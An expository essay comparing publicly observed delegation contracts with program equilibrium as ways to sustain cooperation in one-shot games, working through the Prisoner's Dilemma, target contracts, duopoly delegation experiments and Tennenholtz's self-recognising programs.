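# Enforced Delegation Contracts and Program Equilibrium Compared

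## Why one-shot games call for commitment

Strategic delegation and program equilibrium are two ways for players who meet only once to cooperate, even though each would gain by not cooperating. In both, each player appoints a representative whose instructions the other can inspect, instead of choosing a move directly. In strategic delegation the representative is a delegate with a public pay contract, and in program equilibrium it is a computer program with public code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a practical reason to ask how the two arrangements would differ for parties who could use either. Programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people cannot, and as AI agents begin to transact with each other, games between readable programs become a natural model of their interactions.

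### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Each cell of the table lists Ann's payoff first, then Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two arrested accomplices who can each confess or keep silent. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are common, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*; Robert Axelrod used them in his 1984 book on cooperation. The values measure how much a player wants each outcome, for whatever reason. If Ann cares about Ben, her numbers already include that, so appealing to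 her better nature does not change the game.

Ann does better by defecting, whatever Ben does. If he cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Ann can work this out from her own payoffs, without knowing Ben's or assuming that he is rational. Ben is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

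*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a *Nash equilibrium* as a combination of actions from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can defect and go from 3 to 5. The two outcomes in which only one player defects are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can defect and go from 0 to 1. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection because it gives each player 3 instead of 1. Tossing a coin to decide who defects while the other cooperates would give each player 2.5 on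 average, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Letting the players move in turn does not help. David Hume wrote about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but the one who gets it first has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Suppose Ann moves first and Ben sees what she has done. Ben defects either way, because he gets 5 instead of 3 if she cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if she defected. Ann can work this out in advance. She would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects too.

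This backward reasoning from the last move finds a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which is a set of plans that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points that actual play never reaches. Ben may announce that he will repay cooperation with cooperation, and he would like Ann to believe him, since he would then get 3 instead of 1. But keeping his word would mean turning down 5, and Ann has no reason to think he would.

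### What repetition supplies

Players who meet repeatedly can do better, and how much better depends on how far each can lower the other's payoff. Suppose Ben wants to keep Ann's payoff as low as possible, and cooperates with probability *q*. Ann gets 3*q* on average if she cooperates and 1 + 4*q* if she defects, so she defects. Ben therefore hurts her most by setting *q* to zero, which leaves her with 1. This is her minmax payoff, which *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Manea, 2016) defines as the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who anticipates their actions.

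A payoff is *individually rational* if it is at least the minmax level, which is 1 here. A payoff pair is *feasible* if some joint plan produces it, including a plan that picks the outcome by lottery. In this game, the pairs that meet both conditions form a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), and approximately (4.33, 1) and (1, 4.33). Each of the last two corners comes from a lottery with a one-third chance of mutual cooperation and a two-thirds chance that the player who averages 4.33 defects while the other cooperates.

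A *folk theorem* establishes that a range of payoffs, typically all the feasible and individually rational ones, can arise in equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical version, in which the players repeat a game forever and do not discount the future too heavily. Everyone keeps to the agreed moves until somebody deviates, and from then on the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff.

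Suppose each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma counts δ times as much as the round before it, with δ between 0 and 1. Cooperating forever averages 3 per round. Defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which averages 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. Defecting therefore brings no gain as long as δ is at least one half. The punishment is believable because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single game, so neither player would gain by abandoning it alone.

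Cooperation in the repeated game depends on Ben being able to react in later rounds to what Ann did. It breaks down if both players can foresee the last round, at least if they are rational and each knows that the other is. They will defect in that round whatever has happened, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. In a one-shot game, Ben has no later move with which to react, so there must be some other way to make one player's choice depend on the other's.

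### Schelling on representatives

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied commitments that players make before the decisive move. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to get it for $16,000. If the buyer simply says he will pay no more, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. His statement is now true, and a seller who can see the bet can only take the price or leave it. The buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse. This works only if the seller sees the commitment and the buyer has no way out of it. Schelling notes that the seller could find the third party and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer.

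A representative can commit a player just as the bet does. Schelling describes agents with visible instructions that nobody can change in time, such as a messenger whose principal can no longer reach him before the deadline. He also describes agents with their own interests, such as an insurance company, which can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the motorist it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. In one of Schelling's numerical games, a player who moves second gets 1 if he plays for himself. If he instead hands the move irrevocably to a third party, along with a share of the payoffs that gives the third party different preferences, the opponent changes course. The player then collects 5, gives up 2 and keeps 3.

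Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace the idea of binding public contracts with third parties back at least to Schelling, and use a bargaining example to connect it with subgame perfection. A proposer makes either a low offer, which gives him 5 and the responder 1, or a high offer, which gives him 1 and the responder 5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A threat to refuse the low offer can support a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer makes the high one. That equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because a responder who actually faces the low offer prefers 1 to 0. If the responder first hires a delegate whose contract pays only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, a proposer who can read the contract makes the high offer. The responder is then better off than without the delegate, as long as the delegate's total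 cost is less than 4.

### Why a promise to cooperate is not enough

The obvious way for Ann to use this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, sending a representative with orders to cooperate, leaves her worse off. Ben sees that Ann's side will cooperate, so he defects to get 5 instead of 3. Ann gets 0, less than the 1 she would have had with no commitment.

A firmer commitment would not protect Ann. Suppose she posts a bond that she loses if she defects. Any bond worth more than 2 binds her, because cooperating becomes her better move whatever Ben does, but Ben can still get 5 by defecting. If Ben posted such a bond on his own initiative, Ann would do best to post none.

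A fixed commitment can change what the other side does only if the other side's best reply depends on it, as it did in the examples of the house seller and the proposer. Defection is dominant for Ben: it is his best reply whether Ann cooperates or defects, so neither of the two fixed orders she could give will change what he does. Schelling reaches the same conclusion for a game with the same ranking of outcomes. If the players choose simultaneously, only a pair of promises can be effective. If they move in turn, the second mover must be able to make a promise that is conditional on what the first mover does.

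Suppose again that Ann moves first, with the running payoffs, but that Ben binds himself to cooperate if she cooperates and to defect otherwise. Ann now gets 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates, and Ben gets 3 instead of the 1 he would have got without the commitment. Schelling warns against taking enforcement of such a promise for granted, since it requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due.

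When both players act at once, neither has an earlier move to respond to, and commitments that respond to each other's moves can fail to determine an outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) points out that if Ann commits to match Ben's move and Ben commits to do the opposite of hers, no pair of moves fits both commitments. If both commit to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, so the outcome is still undetermined. Nigel Howard had avoided the problem in 1971 by arranging conditional strategies in levels, each defined over the levels below, but his scheme was complicated and found few applications. Kalai and colleagues have a simpler remedy, in which each commitment responds to the other player's *commitment* rather than to the resulting move.

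Their illustration is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, and the lawyers know one another's types. If Ben hires a flexible lawyer, then with the payoffs of the running example, Ann gets 3 by hiring one too. She would get 1 by hiring a tough lawyer or by being aggressive in person, and 0 by cooperating without a lawyer. It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, and they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

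Kalai and colleagues then prove a folk theorem without repetition. For any two-player game with finitely many strategies, a suitable set of conditional commitments lets every feasible and individually rational payoff pair arise in equilibrium, while each player can still choose to make no commitment. However, they treat the commitments as mathematical objects and leave the question of which ones are natural in real life to later work. The divorce story has the same gap, since it assumes that a flexible lawyer stays flexible even when a cooperative opponent could be exploited.

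Public contracts and readable programs are two ways for players to commit in a one-shot game. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let players (the *principals*) hire *delegates* under contracts that everyone knows, and show that a Pareto-optimal outcome, such as mutual cooperation, can then become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets each player submit a program that can compare its own text with the other player's, and proves that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma then has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

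## Cooperation through publicly observed incentive contracts

Suppose Ann and Ben each hire a delegate to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. The delegates choose simultaneously, so neither can react to the other's move, but each can read the other's pay contract and infer from it what the other is likely to do. Ann can therefore look for a contract under which her delegate cooperates with a delegate who has reason to cooperate and defects against one who does not.

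### The delegation game

In Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, each principal first offers a delegate a contract that states the delegate's pay for every pair of moves the two delegates might make. The delegate accepts or refuses, and a refusal ends the game. Both contracts then become public before the delegates choose their moves. Finally, everyone sees the moves, and each principal pays what the contract prescribes. The moves must be verifiable, meaning the parties can prove them to whoever enforces the contracts.

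Each principal receives the payoff from the original game and pays the delegate out of it. The delegates care about their own pay and will not sign for less than they could earn elsewhere. In Merzoni's (2008) *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, one part of the contract sets the incentives, and a fixed transfer brings the delegate's expected pay to exactly that outside level. The principal can therefore choose any pattern of rewards without raising the delegate's expected pay.

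The game is solved backwards, first by finding an equilibrium between the delegates for each pair of contracts, then by checking whether either principal would gain by signing a different contract, given that both delegates would see it and adjust. The original game doesn't allow this adjustment. Here, if Ben signs a contract that gives his delegate a reason to defect, Ann's delegate can read it and defect too.

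Fershtman and colleagues proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. Merzoni describes the contracts behind this result as *target* schemes. The delegate's pay depends on the principal's payoff, but stops rising once that payoff reaches what the principal gets when the two principals' joint payoff is highest. In the running game that level is 3, so a delegate earns no more for getting the principal 5 than for getting 3, and has no reason to exploit a cooperator.

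The phrase "every Pareto-optimal outcome" is too broad for this game. The outcome that gives Ann 5 and Ben 0 is Pareto optimal, since any change that helps Ben hurts Ann. But it cannot be an equilibrium, because Ben could hire a delegate who earns money only by defecting and get at least 1 before paying the delegate. Polo and Tedeschi exclude such cases by limiting their theorem to outcomes that are individually rational for each principal.

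### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ann could offer a simple contract that pays a positive amount *w* unless her delegate cooperates and Ben's delegate defects, in which case it pays nothing.

| Pay of Ann's delegate | Ben's delegate cooperates | Ben's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's delegate cooperates** | *w* | 0 |
| **Ann's delegate defects** | *w* | *w* |

This is a target contract with the level set at 1. The contract pays nothing when Ann's payoff is 0, and *w* when her payoff is 1, 3 or 5.

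If Ben offers his delegate the same terms, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between the delegates. Each earns *w*, the most the contract pays, so neither can gain by defecting. Ann and Ben get 3 each, before paying their delegates.

Ben cannot do better with a different contract. If his contract leads his delegate to defect with some probability *p* greater than zero, Ann's delegate expects *w*(1 − *p*) from cooperating and *w* from defecting, and therefore defects for certain. Ben then gets 1 when his delegate defects and 0 when his delegate cooperates, for an average of *p*, which is at most 1. If his delegate never defects, Ben can get at most 3, which he already gets. The same reasoning holds for Ann. The two contracts, followed by mutual cooperation, therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

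Each principal pays a delegate's wage out of the payoff of 3, so if a delegate could earn *w* elsewhere, each principal keeps 3 − *w*. Ben could save the wage by playing in person, but he always defects when he plays for himself. Ann's delegate would expect that and defect too, leaving Ben with 1. Hiring a delegate is therefore worth the money as long as *w* is less than 2.

Unlike a promise to cooperate, the contract does not expose Ann to exploitation, but it gives her delegate little reason to cooperate. If Ben's delegate is certain to cooperate, Ann's delegate earns *w* with either move. If Ann's delegate sees any chance that Ben's will defect, defecting pays more, so Ann's delegate will defect. Defecting therefore weakly dominates cooperating, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better.

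Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between these two delegates, because each earns *w* by defecting and would earn nothing by switching alone. They also earn *w* each under mutual cooperation, so they are indifferent between the two equilibria, although their principals each get 3 under cooperation and only 1 under defection.

Ann and Ben can improve on this a little by setting the target at 3 instead of 1. Each contract then pays *w* when the principal gets 3 or 5, a third of *w* when the principal gets 1, and nothing when the principal gets 0. Ann's delegate still defects if there is any chance that Ben's delegate will, so Ben still cannot profit from a contract that leads to defection. But both delegates now earn three times as much from mutual cooperation as from mutual defection, which gives them a shared reason to expect cooperation. Each is still indifferent between cooperating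 and defecting when the other is certain to cooperate.

There is another bad equilibrium, this one among the principals. If Ben's contract rewards only defection, Ann cannot get more than 1 whatever she signs, so she loses nothing by signing the same kind of contract. Ben then loses nothing by keeping his. Publicity alone therefore cannot make mutual cooperation the *only* equilibrium of this game. Something else has to limit the contracts principals may sign, or settle which equilibrium the players choose. Polo and Tedeschi make a related point about the applied literature, where a unique equilibrium usually comes from strong restrictions on the contracts the model allows.

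### A bonus for mutual cooperation

To overcome her delegate's indifference, Ann can add a small bonus *d* when both delegates cooperate. Her delegate then earns *w* + *d* for mutual cooperation and the same as before otherwise. Ann's delegate now strictly prefers to cooperate if Ben's delegate is certain to cooperate, but still strictly prefers to defect if Ben's delegate is certain to defect.

The bonus also gives Ann's delegate a reason to cooperate without being certain that Ben's delegate will. If Ben's delegate defects with probability *p*, Ann's delegate earns (1 − *p*)(*w* + *d*) on average by cooperating and *w* by defecting, so she cooperates when *p* is below *d*/(*w* + *d*).

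Ben can exploit this tolerance with a delegate who defects often enough to profit, but not so often that Ann's delegate stops cooperating. Suppose his contract pays only when the delegates' moves differ: *x* if his delegate defects while Ann's cooperates, and *y* if his delegate cooperates while Ann's defects. Ann's delegate wants to match and Ben's wants to differ, so no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. Both delegates have to randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. Ben's delegate defects with probability *d*/(*w* + *d*), and Ann's cooperates with probability *y*/(*x* + *y*).

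Ben can bring the second probability as close to 1 as he likes by making *y* much larger than *x*. His delegate then almost always faces a cooperator, and Ben's average payoff approaches 3 + 2*d*/(*w* + *d*), which is 2*d*/(*w* + *d*) more than he gets from mutual cooperation.

With a wage of 0.09 and a bonus of 0.01, Ann's delegate tolerates a 10 per cent chance of defection. If Ben sets *y* at 99 times *x*, Ann's delegate cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Before wages, Ben then averages about 3.17, while Ann's average drops to about 2.72. Ben's contract pays most for the outcome that is worst for him, in which his delegate cooperates and Ann's defects. He can afford this because that outcome occurs less than once in a hundred plays.

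A larger bonus makes cooperation sturdier against doubt and easier to exploit, in fixed proportion:

| Bonus *d* | Chance of defection that Ann's delegate tolerates | Upper limit on Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *w*/99 | 1% | 0.02 |
| *w*/9 | 10% | 0.20 |
| *w* | 50% | 1.00 |

Any contract that bases pay only on the two moves faces this trade-off. If it makes cooperating strictly better against an opponent who is certain to cooperate, cooperating is still better against one who defects with a sufficiently small probability, and Ben can hire a delegate who defects that often. So there is no exact equilibrium in which both principals offer such strict incentives and cooperation is certain. With a small bonus they can come close, since neither could then gain more than a few hundredths of a point by changing contracts. Ben's scheme also requires delegates who randomise at the required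 rates, so he cannot exploit the bonus if delegates make only definite moves.

### Two firms choosing quantities

Fershtman and colleagues demonstrated their theorem on a Cournot-type duopoly, a market in which two firms choose at the same time how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) designed such a market for a laboratory test in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*. The price is 60 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the owners run the firms themselves, each produces 20, the price is 20, and each earns 400. If each produced only 15, the price would be 30 and each would earn 450. But an owner whose rival produces 15 does best to produce 22.5 and earn about 506, so producing 15 each is not an equilibrium.

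Suppose each owner hires a manager whose pay rises with the firm's profit up to 450 and stays flat beyond that. If the rival produces 15, a manager can reach 450 with any output from 15 to 30, so he has no reason to produce more than 15. If the rival produces 17, the manager has to produce at least 18 to reach the target. The price then falls to 25 or below, and the rival earns at most 425, which is at least 25 less than it would have earned by producing 15.

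Other outputs do not help the rival either. The two firms can earn at most 900 between them, so if the manager reaches 450, the rival earns at most 450. If the rival produces more than about 17.6, the manager cannot reach the target. The manager then earns most by maximising profit, which means producing half the difference between 60 and the rival's output. The rival's best output is then 30, which again earns it exactly 450. Two target contracts with 15 units from each firm are therefore an equilibrium, at least against rivals who choose a definite output.

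The best-known models of managers' pay lead to the opposite result. Fershtman and Judd and, separately, Sklivas published them in 1987, following work by Vickers in 1985. In these models, the owner can reward a manager only for a mixture of profit and sales. In Huck and colleagues' market, a manager on such a contract maximises profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. A bonus of 12 makes the manager behave as though the price were 12 higher. If only one owner offers it, that owner's firm produces 28 units, the other firm cuts back to 16, and the first owner earns more than before. If both offer it, each firm produces 24 units and the price drops to 12.

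| Profits of owner 1, owner 2 | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 rewards profit only** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Owner 1 adds a sales bonus** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The choice of contract is now itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each owner does better by adding the bonus whatever the other does, so with public contracts both add it and each earns 288 instead of the 400 they would have earned without managers.

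Polo and Tedeschi explain the difference by how a manager responds to the rival's output. In equilibrium, each owner in effect picks a favourite point on the other manager's response curve. A manager on a sales-and-profit contract cuts output by half a unit for every extra unit the rival produces. An owner can shift this curve up or down by changing the bonus, but cannot change its slope. Because the rival's manager always responds to higher output by producing less, owners benefit from making their own managers more aggressive, and 24 units each is the only pair of outputs at which neither owner wants to change the bonus.

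With a smooth response curve, 15 units each can be an equilibrium only if each manager would respond to an extra unit from the rival by producing one more. Polo and Tedeschi show that owners can choose the slope of the response curve if managers' pay may also depend on the rival firm's profit. Any individually rational pair of outputs can then be an equilibrium, including outputs well above 15. The wider range of contracts therefore makes cooperation possible but not inevitable.

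### How far the theorem reaches

Merzoni objects that target contracts would fail under *moral hazard*, where a principal cannot observe the delegate's effort and so has to induce it through pay. A target contract pays the same for a wide range of actions. In the duopoly example, a manager whose rival produces 15 earns the same for any output between 15 and 30, so the manager's other preferences will decide the output. A manager who dislikes the work of producing will stop at 15, as the owners hope, but one who enjoys running a large firm may go up to 30. That output would still bring in 450 for the manager's firm but cut the rival's profit to 225.

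The Prisoner's Dilemma contract has the same problem. If cooperating takes slightly more effort than defecting, a delegate who earns *w* either way will defect. Ann could cover the extra effort with a bonus, but if she does not know how much effort cooperation takes, she may pay too little, so that her delegate defects, or too much, which gives Ben the opening described above. In games where defecting takes more effort, hidden effort favours cooperation. Merzoni's objection therefore shows that target contracts are fragile, though they would survive it in some games. *Observable Contracts as Commitments* (Katz, 2006) obtains a folk theorem that does cover hidden action, by letting the contracts depend on one another.

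Other authors have pointed to limits in the theorem's scope. According to Polo and Tedeschi, Fershtman and colleagues assume separable utility, which roughly means that how much a person values money does not depend on the delegates' actions. They also note that the theorem covers only Pareto-efficient outcomes. Polo and Tedeschi's own version drops the separability assumption and reaches every individually rational outcome, including inefficient ones, but it still assumes that principals and delegates have the same information. Ehud Kalai, a co-author of the 1991 paper, and his colleagues on another paper call the 1991 result a "partial delegation folk theorem" for a special class of games.

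All these results require public contracts, because a principal who could secretly change a contract would pay their delegate to defect while the other delegate, unaware of the change, kept cooperating. Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same under unobservable contracts as without delegation. This holds if everyone knows that the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the ordinary incentive problems between them.

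### Delegates in the laboratory

Huck and colleagues tested the sales-bonus prediction with 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each market had two owners and two managers, and every owner kept the same manager throughout. In each of 15 rounds, the owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added the sales bonus of 12. All four participants then learned both owners' choices, and the managers picked an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28. The experimenters gave everyone payoff tables instead of formulas, and what the managers were paid did not affect the owners' earnings.

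The experiment had three versions, with 24 students in each. In the first, the same two firms faced each other for all 15 years, and the managers chose an output four times a year. In the second, managers also chose four times a year, but the firms met a randomly drawn rival each year. In the third, the rival also changed every year, but managers chose only once a year. In all three, owners were predicted to add the sales bonus, or at least learn to.

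Owners usually did not choose the bonus contract. They chose it in 17.8 per cent of cases with fixed rivals, 16.1 per cent with changing rivals and four choices a year, and 26.7 per cent with changing rivals and one choice a year. With changing rivals and four choices a year, no owner chose it in the final five years.

The managers' behaviour explains why. When only one manager had the sales bonus, that manager should have produced 28 and the other 16. With fixed rivals, the manager with the bonus averaged only 24.3, and the other averaged 23.0 rather than cutting back as predicted. An owner who was alone in offering the bonus therefore earned 293 on average, not the predicted 448. When both owners rewarded only profit, they earned roughly 420 each, judging by their firms' average output. Given how the managers behaved, rewarding only profit was the better choice for an owner in all three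 versions, whatever the other owner did.

Ordinary willingness to cooperate can explain part of this, but Huck and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. They cite earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which people cooperated in about 22 per cent of choices with changing partners and 52 per cent with fixed ones, and cooperated less over time. Owners in their own experiment avoided the bonus contract far more often than that, and increasingly so in two of the three versions. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers disliked earning less than their rivals and accepted lower pay to punish them.

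The experiment offered no target contracts, so it does not test whether public contracts can bring about cooperation. It does bear on the theory's assumption that delegates follow their pay, whatever the kind of contract. The managers departed from this assumption even though the experimenters had simplified the game so that it could be solved by repeatedly eliminating dominated moves. A target contract leaves more to the delegate's own inclinations, because it pays the same for both moves against a cooperator. If human delegates like to reward restraint and punish aggression, that could help to sustain cooperation, but the cooperation would then depend on the delegate's character as much as on the contract.

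Huck and colleagues also describe an experiment that Fershtman and Gneezy published in 2001 on ultimatum bargaining, the game in Koçkesen and Ok's example. Proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate. One possible reason is that responders hesitated to reject an offer when doing so would also hurt the delegate. This explanation depends on sympathy for the delegate, whereas the theory depends on the delegate's incentives.

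Evidence from real firms supports the sales-bonus models more strongly. Potters and Yang (2019) cite a study of executive pay which found that incentives tied to revenue were more common in more concentrated industries, where firms compete in quantities. The pattern appeared only after a rule required companies to disclose executive pay, and it did not appear in industries where firms compete in prices. Both findings are consistent with owners using pay to influence rivals who can see it. Potters and Yang caution that such data often leave the exact form of the contracts unclear, and that competition may affect executive pay as well as be affected by it.

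## Cooperation through programs that read each other's code

The managers in Huck and colleagues' experiment did not respond to their pay as the theory predicted. Ann and Ben can avoid this problem by appointing computer programs, which earn nothing and carry out their instructions as written. They need an instruction that makes one program's move depend on the other program.

### The program game

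In Tennenholtz's model, Ann and Ben each write a program in an agreed language and submit it to a computer. The computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it outputs a move for its player. Tennenholtz traces this possibility to John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions for the machine and a file that the same program or another one can read.

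In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Opening the space counts as cooperation. This would be an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if the programs could only output a move, but they can also compare files, which changes the game.

A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could raise their average payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players' moves are programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the same definition and gives *open-source game* as another name for the program game.

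A program may randomise. In Tennenholtz's language, it outputs a pair of probabilities, where (1, 0) means certain cooperation and (0, 1) means certain defection. The two moves are still simultaneous, as in the original game, so Ann's program can read Ben's text but cannot respond to his move.

This definition works only if every pair of programs produces a pair of moves. If Ann's program runs Ben's to determine its move, and Ben's does the same with Ann's, neither finishes, because each has to complete the other's calculation first. Tennenholtz prevents this by using a language without loops. A program can store a value, compare two items, branch on the result and name a move. Every branch has to end by naming a move, which stops the program. If players used a richer language, he would require each program to reach a move whatever the other programs were.

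Other models allow programs that may run forever and specify what happens if they do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that never halts as if it had made a default move, such as defection. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but gives a payoff of zero to a player whose program never produces a move.

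Players might submit faulty programs. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer does not run a faulty program. The player who submitted it gets a payoff lower than any in the original game, and everyone else gets a payoff higher than any in it. In the running example, if Ben's program were faulty, he would get less than 0 and Ann would get more than 5. No player can gain by switching to a faulty program, and a player who has submitted one can always gain by replacing it, so faulty programs can't upset an equilibrium or be part of one. These payoffs are artificial, but the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't really need them. If the computer entered a defection for every faulty program, submitting one would be just another way to defect.

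### The exact-match program

The program that sustains cooperation is very short:

```
IF the other program's text = my text
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

If Ann and Ben both submit it, the two texts are the same, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.

If Ben submits any other program, Ann's program finds a difference and defects. If Ben's program cooperates with probability *q*, he averages 1 − *q*, which is at most 1, so he loses at least 2 by switching. The same is true for Ann if she alone switches, so two copies of the exact-match program are a program equilibrium. This is Tennenholtz's first theorem, and the proof works for any Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who deviates can never get more than the payoff for mutual defection.

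LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. They also point out that it is *unexploitable*, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. An opponent can exploit an unconditional promise to cooperate by defecting.

The program's condition compares the two programs' texts. If both players instead promise to match each other's move, the outcome is undetermined. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, rejects that rule as not algorithmic, but finds nothing illogical in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me". Both texts are fixed before either program runs, so whether they match has a definite answer.

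### Versions before 2004

The idea is about twenty years older than Tennenholtz's paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, started from Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. Howard thought the argument unusual and did not try to defend it for people. He replaced the people with programs that receive each other's code, so a vague claim about similar minds became a comparison of two files. He credits Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players who carry a number encoding their own program on their foreheads. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Binmore himself regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

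Howard imagined a tournament in which every program meets every other program once, with a time limit on each calculation. Suppose five programs always defect and five are copies of the exact-match program. With the payoffs of the running example, each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each exact-match program gets 1 against each of the five defectors and 3 against each of its four copies, for a total of 17.

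Howard gives two answers to the objection that two identical programs are really a single player and so face no Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could compare only the subroutines they use for this game and differ in everything else. Or one could write two different programs, each of which cooperates with the other but not with a copy of itself. The second answer seems stronger because it shows that the programs don't have to be the same to cooperate, as long as each can identify the program it is meant to cooperate with.

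Just before publication, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently obtained the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard wrote his program in BASIC. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee found a formula in the language of recursion theory, the mathematics of what can be computed.

Rubinstein then placed the idea in a *machine game*, in which each player chooses a machine that receives a description of the other player's machine. Two copies of the self-recognising machine form an equilibrium and produce mutual cooperation. He also stated that in any two-player game, a pair of moves can arise in equilibrium if each player has a move that keeps the other from getting more than the agreed payoff. Rubinstein therefore showed before Tennenholtz that such programs can cooperate and that the idea reaches beyond the Prisoner's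 Dilemma. Tennenholtz's paper added an explicit formal language and a theorem that covers randomised moves and any number of players.

### How a program can refer to its own text

The exact-match program refers to its own text, and the easy way to allow this is to build self-reference into the language. Tennenholtz's language includes the term MY PROGRAM, which stands for the text of the program that contains it. With two players this term is unnecessary, because a program with access to both submitted files can check whether they are equal.

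Without such help, a program has to get its own text from inside itself. It cannot store a complete copy, because it would then be longer than the copy it contained. Howard's solution is to store only half. The program consists of instructions, *A*, followed by *A* in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Only a program identical to the one doing the checking passes both checks.

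His BASIC program does this in 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 store those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. It goes through the stored data twice. On the first pass, it compares each stored line with one of the other program's instructions. On the second, it puts DATA in front of each line and compares the result with the other program's stored lines.

A *quine* is a program that reproduces its own source code. The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, shows that for any computable rule that turns two texts into a move, there is a program that applies the rule to its own text and its opponent's. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the theorem to prove that a self-recognising player exists, without constructing one. A built-in reference to a program's own text is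 therefore convenient but not necessary, at least in a language that can express quines.

### Beyond mutual cooperation

Ann and Ben may want to agree on something other than mutual cooperation. Suppose they settle on a plan in which Ben always cooperates and Ann cooperates half the time. Ann then averages 4, halfway between 3 and 5, and Ben averages 1.5. The two of them now have to do different things, so it might seem that they need different programs, and a comparison of texts would fail. Tennenholtz avoids this by letting a program look up its own player's number, its *index*. Both players submit one text that contains both parts:

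```
Agreed move for player 1: cooperate with probability 1/2
Agreed move for player 2: cooperate
Player 1's punishment of player 2: defect
Player 2's punishment of player 1: defect

IF I am not player 1 AND player 1's text is not my text
THEN make my punishment move against player 1 and stop
IF I am not player 2 AND player 2's text is not my text
THEN make my punishment move against player 2 and stop
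Make my agreed move
```

Ann is player 1 and Ben is player 2. If both submit this text, neither check finds a difference, and each program plays its agreed move. If Ben submits something else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1 instead of 1.5. If Ann submits something else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1 instead of 4.

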